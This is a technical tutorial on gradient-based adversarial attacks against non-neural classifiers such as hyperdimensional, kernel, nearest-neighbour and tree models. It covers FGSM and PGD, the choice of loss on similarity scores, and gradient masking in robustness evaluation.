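# Gradient Attacks on Non-Neural Classifiers: Losses, Encoders, Activation Functions and Misleading Gradients

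## What a gradient attack needs from a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. The alteration can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which changed how the image-recognition network GoogLeNet classified it. Simple models are vulnerable too. They also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. Shifting the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

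The usual way to find such inputs is to follow a gradient. The attacker defines a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, computes how it changes with each input coordinate, and moves the input in the direction that raises it. For a neural network, the loss and derivatives already exist because training used them. Other classifiers learn by adding vectors, splitting data at thresholds, or storing the training examples, and many of these never had a loss. To test them with the same attacks, an evaluator has to supply whatever loss or derivatives are missing. The attack only needs derivatives of the prediction rule, which limits how much the evaluator has to add.

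### The attack as a maximisation

*Hyperdimensional Computing for Resilient Edge Learning* (Barkam, Jeon and colleagues, 2023) defines a white-box attack as one in which the adversary knows the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gradient attacks are normally white-box because computing an exact derivative requires the parameters.

The attacker also needs a limit on the change δ, since without one they could simply replace the 3 with a 7. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, caps the size of δ in a stated norm. The infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A value of ε means little without its norm, because the two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit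 change by 0.25, the infinity norm is 0.25 and the Euclidean norm is 7. A Euclidean budget of 7 would also let the attacker turn 49 pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone, which would exceed an infinity-norm budget of 0.25.

Nearly every classifier in this literature computes a score for each class and picks the largest. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, accordingly call δ an adversarial perturbation if it stays within the budget and changes which score is largest. To look for one, the attacker solves, or tries to solve, this problem:

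maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its true class and L is the loss. The altered input must also be valid, so pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The attack raises L to change the predicted class, so its success depends on whether another class ends up with the largest score, not on how much L rises.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. In symbols, it is one minus the probability that some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the prediction differ from y. Nobody can try every δ, so an evaluator runs a particular attack and counts the inputs that are still classified correctly. The resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may lower it. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry,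 Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It kept more than 64% accuracy against attackers without access to its internals, and 46% against an iterative white-box attack.

### FGSM and PGD

For a small δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x) + g·δ, where the gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y) contains the loss's derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. The δ that most increases this approximation depends on the norm used to limit its size. The infinity norm lets each coordinate move by up to ε independently, so the best δ moves each one by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. This raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The Euclidean norm instead limits the overall length of δ to ε, and the best choice is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, a step along the gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*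 (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) derives this as the direction of steepest ascent.

The infinity-norm answer is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For logistic regression this is the worst possible input within the budget, because the loss depends on a linear score and always rises as that score moves toward the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why tiny changes are enough to cause a misclassification. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs while ε stays the same. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude.

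On a curved loss a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is projection back into the allowed region. For the infinity norm, projection clips every coordinate to within ε of its original value. For the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer, and the step usually follows the normalised gradient rather than its sign. In both cases the attacker also clips to the legal range of inputs. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative loss, which increases the loss itself. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed for speed rather than for finding the best attack, and cites earlier results in which repeated small steps did better.

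PGD is not guaranteed to maximize the loss either, because the loss generally has many local maxima as a function of δ and the attack may stop at a poor one. The standard remedy is to restart from random points inside the budget and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack that uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence for neural networks on the two image sets they used, but I would not extend it to a classifier with jumps in its prediction rule. The gradient of such a classifier can be exactly zero, and then its sign is zero too. When this happens, FGSM returns the input unchanged, PGD stays at its starting point, and the evaluator records a robust accuracy close to the ordinary accuracy.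 This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients fail to lead to adversarial examples that exist.

### From the loss back to the input

To see where zeros can come from, it helps to write a classifier as a chain of simple functions. A generic version has four links:

1. z = Bx + b. The encoding matrix B, often random, projects the input into another space, usually a larger one, and b is a fixed offset.
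2. h = a(z). The activation function a acts on each coordinate of z separately. It might be a cosine or a sign.
3. sₖ = S(h, cₖ). Each class k has a stored vector cₖ, and the score sₖ measures how well h matches it, for example by an inner product.
4. The prediction is the class with the largest sₖ.

The fourth link is useless to a gradient attack. A small change to the scores almost never changes which is largest, so the predicted label is flat nearly everywhere. Attackers therefore compute the loss from the scores instead of the label. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) did this for support vector machines. Its formulation applies to any classifier whose underlying score is differentiable.

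The chain rule does the rest. The Jacobian of a function with several outputs is the matrix of all its partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The Jacobian of a chain is the product of the Jacobians of its links. When the chain ends in a single number, such as a loss, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = Bᵀ · diag(a′(z)) · Jᵀ · ∇ₛL

where ∇ₛL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to h, and the superscript ᵀ marks a transpose. The activation function contributes a diagonal matrix because each coordinate of h depends on only one coordinate of z. The projection contributes B itself, since the Jacobian of a linear map is its own matrix.

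A typical hyperdimensional classifier for MNIST takes 784 pixels, encodes them as 10,000 coordinates and scores ten classes. The attacker works through the product from right to left, starting with ten numbers, one per class. Under the common cross-entropy loss, these are the class probabilities computed from the scores, with 1 subtracted for the true class. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives 10,000 numbers that measure how the loss changes with each coordinate of h. The attacker scales each of them by the slope of the activation function at that point. Multiplying by Bᵀ then gives 784 numbers, one per pixel, and FGSM uses only their signs.

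Working backwards from the loss reduces the computation. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) explains that with a scalar loss at the end of the chain, the calculation begins with a vector and each further multiplication yields another vector, which avoids large matrix products. According to *You Only Linearize Once* (2022), reverse-mode differentiation gets its name because the transposed links compose in the opposite order to the original ones. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that back-propagation is a special case of this method. It doesn't require a neural network, although people associate it with them. A cruder alternative is to change each input coordinate slightly in turn and measure the effect on the loss. By Blondel and Roulet's count for forward differences, this takes 785 evaluations of the model for one gradient of a 784-pixel image.

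One problem for gradient attacks on non-neural classifiers is that the gradient is a product. If the activation function's slope is zero at every coordinate, the whole gradient is zero, however informative the other factors are.

The formula also makes these attacks possible because it contains derivatives with respect to x only. The matrix B, the offset b and the class vectors cₖ enter as fixed numbers, so it does not matter whether a learning algorithm set them by minimising a loss, counting votes or drawing them at random. Barkam and colleagues relied on this when they built what they describe as the first gradient-based attack on hyperdimensional classifiers, whose training involves no loss function. They added a loss on top of the trained model's similarity scores and backpropagated its gradient through the activation function and the encoding matrix.

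### Smooth links, steps and lookups

The difficulty of a gradient attack therefore depends on the kind of link between input and scores. A smooth link has a derivative that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. A step, such as the sign function or rounding, is flat except at its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A lookup uses its input as a key to fetch a stored entry from a table. Blondel and Roulet observe that the result of a lookup is differentiable with respect to the stored entries but not with respect to the key, and in these attacks the input determines the key. Five families of classifier show most combinations of these links.

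Hyperdimensional classifiers represent inputs as hypervectors, which are vectors with thousands of coordinates. Random hypervectors of that length are nearly orthogonal, and two operations rely on this. Bundling adds hypervectors coordinate by coordinate, and the sum stays similar to each of its parts. Binding multiplies them coordinate by coordinate to give a hypervector unlike either factor, and it can be used to tie a value to a position. In binary versions such as *ImageHD* (2026), binding is an exclusive-or and bundling is a majority vote in each coordinate. Training the simplest kind of model means encoding every training input and bundling the results for each class into a class hypervector. More elaborate versions then go over the data again and correct the class hypervectors after each mistake. The classifier assigns a new input to the class whose hypervector is most similar to the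 input's own, usually measured by cosine similarity.

The cosine is smooth, so the question is the encoder, and encoders differ a great deal. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, describe two widely used families:

- The sinusoid encoder computes cos(Bx + b) · sin(Bx) in each coordinate, with a random B, and is smooth from end to end.
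- The record-based encoder rounds each feature to one of a number of levels, fetches the hypervector stored for that level, binds it to a hypervector for the feature's position and bundles the lot. The rounding is a step and the fetching is a lookup.

Another common encoder, sign(Bx), is a smooth projection followed by a step. *G-Net* (Aghasi, Pourmand and colleagues, 2025) starts from this encoder. Bundling can also include a step. *Primitive-Driven Acceleration of Hyperdimensional Computing for Real-Time Image Classification* (2026), for example, defines bundling as a sum followed by a sign. That sign blocks the gradient if it is inside the encoder, where it lies on the path from input to score, but not if it is applied only while building the class hypervectors, which is finished before the attack begins.

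A kernel machine, such as a support vector machine, scores an input by comparing it with training examples. Its score for a class is a weighted sum, f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the kernel K measures the similarity of x to the training example xᵢ and training sets the weights αᵢ. With the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), every step from the input to the scores is smooth. The gradient of each similarity is −2γ·K(x, xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ), which points towards the training example and shrinks towards zero far from it. The Laplacian kernel is smooth except for a kink where x coincides with a training example. Although the model stores training data, it performs no lookup, because it sums over the same stored examples for every input.

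Random-feature classifiers approximate kernel machines with less computation. They multiply the input by a random matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and compute linear scores from the result. Yadav and colleagues point out that the computation per prediction then no longer depends on the number of training examples. If the nonlinear function is a cosine, every step is smooth. A hyperdimensional classifier with a sinusoid encoder has almost the same structure, and Barkam and colleagues motivate their encoder by its approximation of the Gaussian kernel. The two classifiers differ mainly in how their class vectors are obtained, which an attacker can ignore.

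A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set. Given a new input, it measures the distance to every stored example, selects the k closest and takes a vote among their labels. The distances are smooth, apart from a kink at zero in the Euclidean case. The selection is a step function, because the set of the k closest changes only when two examples swap places in the ranking, and reading off their labels is a lookup. The vote counts are therefore flat almost everywhere, even though the distances contain information about which way to move the input.

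Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are the least suited to gradient attacks. Each tree compares individual features with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which stores a value. The ensemble then adds or averages these values. This final step is smooth, but the threshold comparisons and leaf lookups before it are not. The scores are therefore constant, with zero gradient, within any small box of inputs that crosses no threshold. The gradient in "gradient-boosted" is used in training and does not give the attacker a usable gradient at prediction time.

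### The order of work

For a classifier of any of these kinds, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

1. Write out the chain from the input to the scores, treat the trained parameters as constants, and mark each link as smooth, step or lookup.
2. Choose a loss on the scores. This takes some thought when the scores are cosines or vote counts, because losses designed for neural networks expect numbers on a different scale.
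3. Go back through the chain link by link. Use the true derivative where it exists and is informative. Elsewhere put in a surrogate derivative, a made-up slope for the backward pass, or replace the link with a smooth stand-in.
4. Run FGSM as a quick test and then PGD with several restarts, at more than one budget, and score every altered input with the original classifier, not with a stand-in.
5. Check the gradients before reporting the robust accuracy. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or the gradient may have been zero or pointing the wrong way.

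## Choosing the loss on similarity scores

A loss that counted errors would change only when the predicted label changed, so it would give the attacker no useful gradient. The attacker therefore maximises a function of the scores, but this function can increase while the prediction stays the same. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many published evaluations used inconsistent losses. Even an optimiser that always finds the maximum of such a loss can return an input that the classifier still labels correctly.

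The example for every loss in this section is a ten-class hyperdimensional classifier and an input whose cosine similarity is 0.50 to the true class, 0.40 to the nearest rival, 0.20 to a third class and 0.10 to each of the other seven. The margin is therefore 0.10. The gradient of each loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten cosines, and only the weights differ between losses.

### The gradient of one cosine

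For a class hypervector C and an encoded input h, the score is

s = C·h / (|C||h|)

where |·| is the Euclidean norm. Both the numerator and the |h| in the denominator depend on h. Differentiating the numerator gives C/(|C||h|). The derivative of 1/|h| is −h/|h|³, and multiplying it by C·h/|C| gives −s·h/|h|². Together:

∇ₕs = C/(|C||h|) − s·h/|h|²

This vector is orthogonal to h. Its inner product with h is C·h/(|C||h|) − s·|h|²/|h|², and both terms equal s. The inner product is zero because a cosine depends only on the direction of h, so making h longer or shorter cannot change it. The gradient of any loss built from cosines is also orthogonal to h, because it is a weighted sum of vectors orthogonal to h. An evaluator can check an implementation by confirming that the inner product of h and the gradient with respect to h is zero up to rounding.

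Dividing by |h| does not change which class wins, because |h| is the same for every class, but it does change the gradient. Without the division, an attack on C·h/|C| can lower the true class's score by shrinking h, which shrinks all ten scores in proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

The simplest attack loss is −s for the true class, which the attacker raises by lowering that one cosine. A binary support vector machine has a single score and predicts from its sign, so lowering that score is consistent with the goal of changing the prediction. Biggio and colleagues attacked such machines this way, with a density term added to the objective. When there are several classes, each with its own score, Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, point out that the attack can lower the two highest scores together without ever swapping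 their order.

For cosines, the gradient formula shows when this happens. A small step of h that lowers the true class's cosine s_y changes the cosine s_j of a rival in proportion to

−( cos(C_j, C_y) − s_j·s_y )

so the rival falls too whenever the two class hypervectors resemble each other more than the product of their cosines with h. Suppose that in the example the true class and its nearest rival have hypervectors with a cosine of 0.7. The product s_j·s_y is 0.2, so the rival falls in proportion to 0.5 while the true class falls in proportion to 0.75. Two thirds of the drop in the true class's score does nothing for the attack. Class hypervectors can easily be that similar if they bundle images with a lot in common, such as digits on the same black background.

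Pulling h towards one chosen class works better than pushing it away from the true one. If the angle between h and the chosen class's hypervector is less than half the angle from that hypervector to the nearest other class hypervector, the classifier must predict the chosen class. When class hypervectors are nearly orthogonal, this means an angle below 45 degrees, or a cosine above 0.71. The attack often succeeds at a much lower cosine. Lowering the true class's cosine gives no comparable guarantee until it is close to −1.

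### Targeted and untargeted signs

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts anything other than the true class y. A targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Robust accuracy is accuracy under untargeted attacks. As Tramèr and colleagues note, papers proposing attacks tend to use targeted ones, because a targeted success is also an untargeted success. Papers proposing defences tend to use untargeted ones, because a model that resists those resists targeted ones too.

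A loss such as cross-entropy increases as the model does worse on the given class, so an untargeted attacker ascends L(x, y) and a targeted attacker descends L(x, t). A similarity score increases as the model does better on that class, so the untargeted attacker instead descends the similarity to y and the targeted attacker ascends the similarity to t.

The published formula for hyperdimensional classifiers leaves this unclear. Barkam and colleagues print their loss as

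J = C·H / (|C||H|) − 1

where H is the encoded input, and their FGSM step adds ε·sign(∇ₓJ) to the input. The −1 disappears on differentiation, so the step ascends a cosine. They describe y as "the target label". If that means a class the attacker wants the model to predict, the formula is right for a targeted attack. But "target" is also the ordinary word in supervised learning for the correct answer. If y is the true class, the step makes the input more similar to its own class, and an untargeted attack defeats itself.

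Their stated goal is untargeted, to minimise accuracy. They also report that the attacks succeeded, which would be hard to explain if the code had always moved inputs towards the true class. A cosine loss is usually written 1 − cos, and gradient ascent on that loss does lower the similarity, so the sign was most likely reversed in print. *Comprehensive Analysis of Hyperdimensional Computing against Gradient Based Attacks*, a shorter paper from the same year by Barkam, Jeon and colleagues, doesn't resolve the question because it gives the same FGSM formula and the same description of y but no cosine loss. Both papers use mean squared error as the FGSM loss for the neural network they compare against, so at least in the paper that prints the cosine loss, the attacks on the two kinds of model used different losses.

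Anyone reimplementing the attack can check the sign by measuring the margin before and after one small step, which should reduce the margin for most inputs. If accuracy stays level or rises as ε grows from zero, the sign is probably wrong.

### Cross-entropy on cosines

The standard loss for neural networks converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability:

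pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  L = −ln p_y

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇s_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ·∇sᵢ

The attack lowers the true class's score with weight 1 − p_y and raises the rivals' scores with the same total weight, divided in proportion to their probabilities. The signed weights sum to zero because adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. This improves on the single cosine because any component shared by all the class hypervectors cancels, so none of the perturbation goes toward lowering every score at once.

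Neural networks produce scores on whatever scale training arrives at, and a difference of 10 between two classes is nothing unusual. Cosines cannot differ by more than 2. Barkam and colleagues pass theirs through a softmax with no temperature, the constant by which one can divide the scores beforehand. With ten classes, the highest probability that this arrangement can produce comes when one cosine is 1 and the other nine are −1:

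e / (e + 9/e) ≈ 2.718 / 6.029 ≈ 0.45

So even a perfect match has a probability below 0.5. In the running example, the true class has a probability of 0.136 and the nearest rival 0.123, while the seven least similar classes have 0.091 each. The distribution is almost uniform, although the model's ranking is clear.

This flatness does not affect the size of a step. FGSM and infinity-norm PGD use only the sign of each coordinate, and a Euclidean step along the normalised gradient uses only its direction, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant changes neither. The gradient also cannot vanish as the model becomes more certain, because 1 − p_y never falls below 0.55. The gradient's size does matter in attacks that balance the loss against the length of the perturbation, such as the one Tramèr and colleagues describe as maximising L − λ·‖δ‖, but there a search over λ can compensate.

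Flatness does change the direction of the attack. In the example, the nearest rival receives only 14% of the upward push and the third class receives 12%. The other seven classes share 74%, although none of those seven is a plausible wrong answer. The attack moves h away from the true class and roughly towards the average of the other nine, which may not resemble any particular class.

It also makes the loss inconsistent. Consider two ways of altering the example, both leaving the true class at 0.50:

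- All nine rivals rise to 0.45. The loss is 2.26 and the classifier is still correct.
- Only the nearest rival moves, to 0.55. The loss is 2.01 and the classifier is wrong.

Maximising cross-entropy can lead an attacker to choose a failed attack over a successful one. With ten classes, if the true class still has the highest score, its probability is at least 1/10 and the loss is at most ln 10, about 2.30. Any loss above that value therefore means a misclassification, but a lower loss may not show whether the attack succeeded.

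The remedy is to multiply the cosines by a scale α before the softmax, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/α. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so the evaluator can do it even if the original model didn't. In the running example, the nearest rival's share of the upward push rises from 14% at α = 1 to 67% at α = 10 and 97% at α = 20. At α = 50, the loss also ranks the two alterations above correctly, at 0.55 for the failure and 2.58 for the success.

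Accidentally applying softmax twice can make the flatness worse. Many libraries' cross-entropy functions apply a softmax internally, so if the model already ends in one, the loss receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of cosines, and the highest possible probability drops to e/(e + 9), about 0.23. The attack still runs and causes some misclassifications, so nothing alerts the evaluator to the mistake.

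### When the scale is too large

Raising α indefinitely causes the opposite failure. As p_y approaches 1, every weight in the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. This matters to a sign-based attack only because computers have limited precision. Croce and Hein explain that single-precision numbers have a limited range of exponents, so a very small gradient becomes exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) traces several alternative losses back to Carlini and Wagner's observation of this vanishing gradient.

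The failure happens in two stages as α times the margin grows. Once the product passes about 17, single precision rounds p_y to exactly 1. The true class's weight is then zero, so the attack raises the rivals' scores without lowering the true class's score. Somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats the smallest numbers, the rivals' weights also become zero, and the whole gradient is zero.

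Hyperdimensional classifiers can reach this range by accident. If h and the class hypervectors each have 10,000 coordinates of +1 or −1, their inner product is 10,000 times their cosine. Both scores give the same predictions, but the margin of 0.10 in cosine becomes 1,000 in inner product. A softmax applied to the inner products then has a gradient of exactly zero, which makes the model appear unbreakable. Applying it to the cosines instead gives a flat softmax whose gradient still has usable signs.

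Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a neural network trained for CIFAR-10. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and an infinity-norm budget of 0.031, after dividing the network's scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original scores, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack barely lowered the accuracy. Dividing the scores left every prediction unchanged but gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. In their larger comparison, the best cross-entropy attack left this network with 79% accuracy, against 81% on unaltered images. The same kind of attack with the margin as its loss left it with about 40%.

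### The margin and the difference-of-logits ratio

The margin loss involves only the two scores that decide the outcome:

L = maxᵢ≠y sᵢ − s_y

This is the negative of the margin, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. So it is consistent about the one thing that matters: an optimiser that finds its maximum finds an adversarial example if there is one. The literature often calls it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. If j is the current nearest rival, its gradient for cosines is

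∇ₕL = (C_j/|C_j| − C_y/|C_y|)/|h| − (s_j − s_y)·h/|h|²

The weights are +1 for the nearest rival and −1 for the true class, whatever the scores are. The loss has no softmax that could flatten or saturate, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a temperature. At the decision boundary, the second term vanishes and the attack moves h along the difference between the two normalised class hypervectors.

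One weakness is that the loss considers only one rival class at a time. The class closest at the start may be harder to reach within the budget than one that starts further away. The nearest rival can also change from step to step, so the attack makes a little progress towards each of two classes and reaches neither. Croce and Hein add that the margin loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

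Their own proposal, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, removes this dependence. "Logits" is the usual name for a neural network's scores before the softmax. With s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and s₍₃₎ as the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores,

DLR = −( s_y − maxᵢ≠y sᵢ ) / ( s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎ )

Multiplying every score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every score, leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive for a misclassified one.

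Its gradient shows what the denominator does. For a correctly classified input, let r be the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the first and third. Up to a positive factor, the gradient is

∇s₍₂₎ − (1 − r)·∇s₍₁₎ − r·∇s₍₃₎

In the running example r is 1/3, so the attack raises the nearest rival with weight 1, and lowers the true class with weight 2/3 and the third class with weight 1/3. As the top two scores come together, r goes to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin loss. A problem arises when the true class leads clearly and its two rivals are almost level. With scores of 0.50, 0.11 and 0.10, r is 0.975, so the attack lowers the third class with weight 0.975 and the true class with weight only 0.025. The loss requires at least three classes, and it is undefined if the top three scores tie.

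To compare the losses, Croce and Hein attacked 43 neural networks trained to resist infinity-norm attacks, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average accuracy after the attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Although the last two averages are close, on one network the best attack with the margin loss left 57% accuracy and the best with DLR left 35%. The margin loss never beat DLR by more than five points. For networks trained against Euclidean attacks, the choice of loss made little difference. None of these models scored inputs by cosine similarity, so the margin loss and DLR may rank differently on similarity scores. The scale problem that separates both from cross-entropy still applies to those scores, because it depends only on the numbers entering the softmax.

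A way round the single-rival weakness is to run a separate targeted attack for each wrong class and count the input as broken if any run succeeds. The targeted margin loss is simply s_t − s_y. The targeted form of DLR is

−( s_y − s_t ) / ( s₍₁₎ − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2 )

and it needs four classes. Without the altered denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target happened to be the third-ranked class. Croce and Hein used nine targets per image, and this gave lower accuracy than the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 network it fell from 48% to 36%. On MNIST, the image set most common in hyperdimensional work, the untargeted attack was slightly stronger on six of nine networks, so it makes sense to run both.

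### The quotient of two scores

Han and Rubinstein chose a ratio for a different reason. They wanted a multiclass attack on support vector machines that would avoid lowering the top two scores together. If i is the leading class and j the runner-up, with scores fᵢ and fⱼ, their method descends fᵢ/fⱼ. While fⱼ is positive, each step follows the direction

−∇fᵢ + (fᵢ/fⱼ)·∇fⱼ

up to a positive factor. The margin loss gives the two classes equal weight. The quotient gives the runner-up more, in proportion to how far behind it is.

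In the running example, the losses weight the gradients of the cosines as follows. Each row is scaled so that its largest absolute weight is 1, and a plus sign means that the attack raises that class's cosine.

| Loss | True class (0.50) | Nearest rival (0.40) | Third class (0.20) | Each of the other seven (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class's cosine | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, scale 1 | −1 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
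| Cross-entropy, scale 20 | −1 | +0.97 | +0.02 | +0.002 |
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.67 | +1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Quotient | −0.80 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Han and Rubinstein object to using the difference fᵢ − fⱼ instead of the quotient fᵢ/fⱼ because it has the same flaw as descending one score: both scores and their difference can decrease while fᵢ stays larger. This is true, but it applies equally to the quotient. If the scores fall from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.2, the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the quotient from 3 to 2, but class i still leads. Any loss can improve before the attack succeeds. Descending a single score has a more serious flaw, because no value short of its minimum shows that the order has changed. The difference does show this when it reaches zero, which for positive scores happens exactly when the quotient reaches 1.

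The remark therefore gives no reason to reject the margin loss, and their experiments compare the quotient only with a baseline that descends one score. They trained support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel (γ = 0.5) on MNIST and counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction within 30 steps. Descending the top score succeeded on 24.4% and 23.7% of inputs for two such models. The quotient succeeded on 100% for all five models they tested, with changes of about the same total size as in the baseline's successful cases. It also reached 100% at every γ they tried between 0.01 and 10. For linear machines both methods always succeeded, but the quotient cut the average total change from about 28 to about 20. The attacks had a step limit but no fixed ε, so these success rates don't translate directly into robust accuracy.

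Part of the gain may come from how the quotient weights the two scores' gradients, not only from including a second class. The gradient of fᵢ/fⱼ points in the same direction as the gradient of ln fᵢ − ln fⱼ, which divides each score's gradient by the score. This could help where kernel scores are nearly flat. A run with the plain difference fᵢ − fⱼ would have separated the two explanations.

Negative scores undermine the method. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, its success rate was only 71.2%, against 38.2% for descending one score, and Han and Rubinstein found that the second-highest score there was always negative. On a small network of Gaussian units, where the runner-up was negative too, the quotient did slightly worse than the baseline, with 74.1% against 79.9%. They say only that decreasing the quotient may not work in this situation. The derivative explains what goes wrong.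 With fᵢ positive and fⱼ negative, the direction of descent becomes

+∇fᵢ + |fᵢ/fⱼ|·∇fⱼ

so the attack raises the true class along with the runner-up. It can still succeed if a step carries the runner-up above zero, because the correct signs then return, and this may be how it reached 71.2%. If both scores are negative, the attack raises the true class and lowers the runner-up, which is the reverse of what the attacker wants.

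The same problem appeared when they tried to turn MNIST digits into a chosen class. Hardly any digits became a 0, whose score was always negative. Over half of those that did had started as 6s, so they first turned each digit into a 6 and then towards a 0, which doubled the success rate. With only two classes the method fails altogether, because the two scores are negatives of each other and their quotient is always −1.

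Cosines can also be negative. Adding 1 to each would prevent this, but the quotient in the running example would then be 1.50/1.40, or about 1.07, and its gradient would point in almost the same direction as that of the margin loss. There is little reason to prefer the quotient for a classifier based on cosines.

### Two defences that fell to a different loss

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences. Two of them classify much as a hyperdimensional model does, by comparing an encoded input with one stored vector per class.

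One defence trains a network to place each input near a fixed centre for its class and predicts the class with the nearest centre. The original evaluation used the negative distances as scores and attacked them with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest score was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap so large that the gradient is zero in single precision. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered the accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's centre in turn, which brought the accuracy below 0.5%. They left as an exercise whether the margin loss would also work. Croce and Hein had in effect already tested this on a network with the same defence, where their best cross-entropy attack left 86% accuracy and the margin loss left less than 1%.

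The other defence borrows from error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a random-looking codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each bit. A sigmoid function maps each network's output to between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks the class whose codeword is closest to the resulting vector. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an infinity-norm budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

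They found the cause in the code connecting the scores to the loss, which took the logarithm of the sigmoid outputs, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. This chain is numerically very unstable. When they removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, accuracy at 0.031 fell from 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts for each, and kept any successful input found along the way. Because they changed the loss and removed the sigmoid in the same step, it is unclear how much of the first drop each change caused.

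## Going back through the activation function and the encoding matrix

Each loss in the previous section gives the attacker a gradient g with respect to the encoded input h. For an encoder of the form h = φ(Bx), the attacker gets the gradient with respect to the input x by multiplying g by the slopes of φ and then by Bᵀ.

Write z = Bx. Raising pixel j by a tiny amount t moves each zᵢ by Bᵢⱼ·t, which changes the loss by φ′(zᵢ)·gᵢ times that amount. Adding up these effects gives

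∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ · φ′(zᵢ) · gᵢ

For all the pixels together, this becomes

∇ₓL = Bᵀ( φ′(Bx) ⊙ g )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the encoder adds an offset b before the activation function, the slope becomes φ′(Bx + b) and nothing else changes. With 784 pixels and 10,000 coordinates, multiplying by Bᵀ takes 7.84 million multiplications, the same number as encoding the image.

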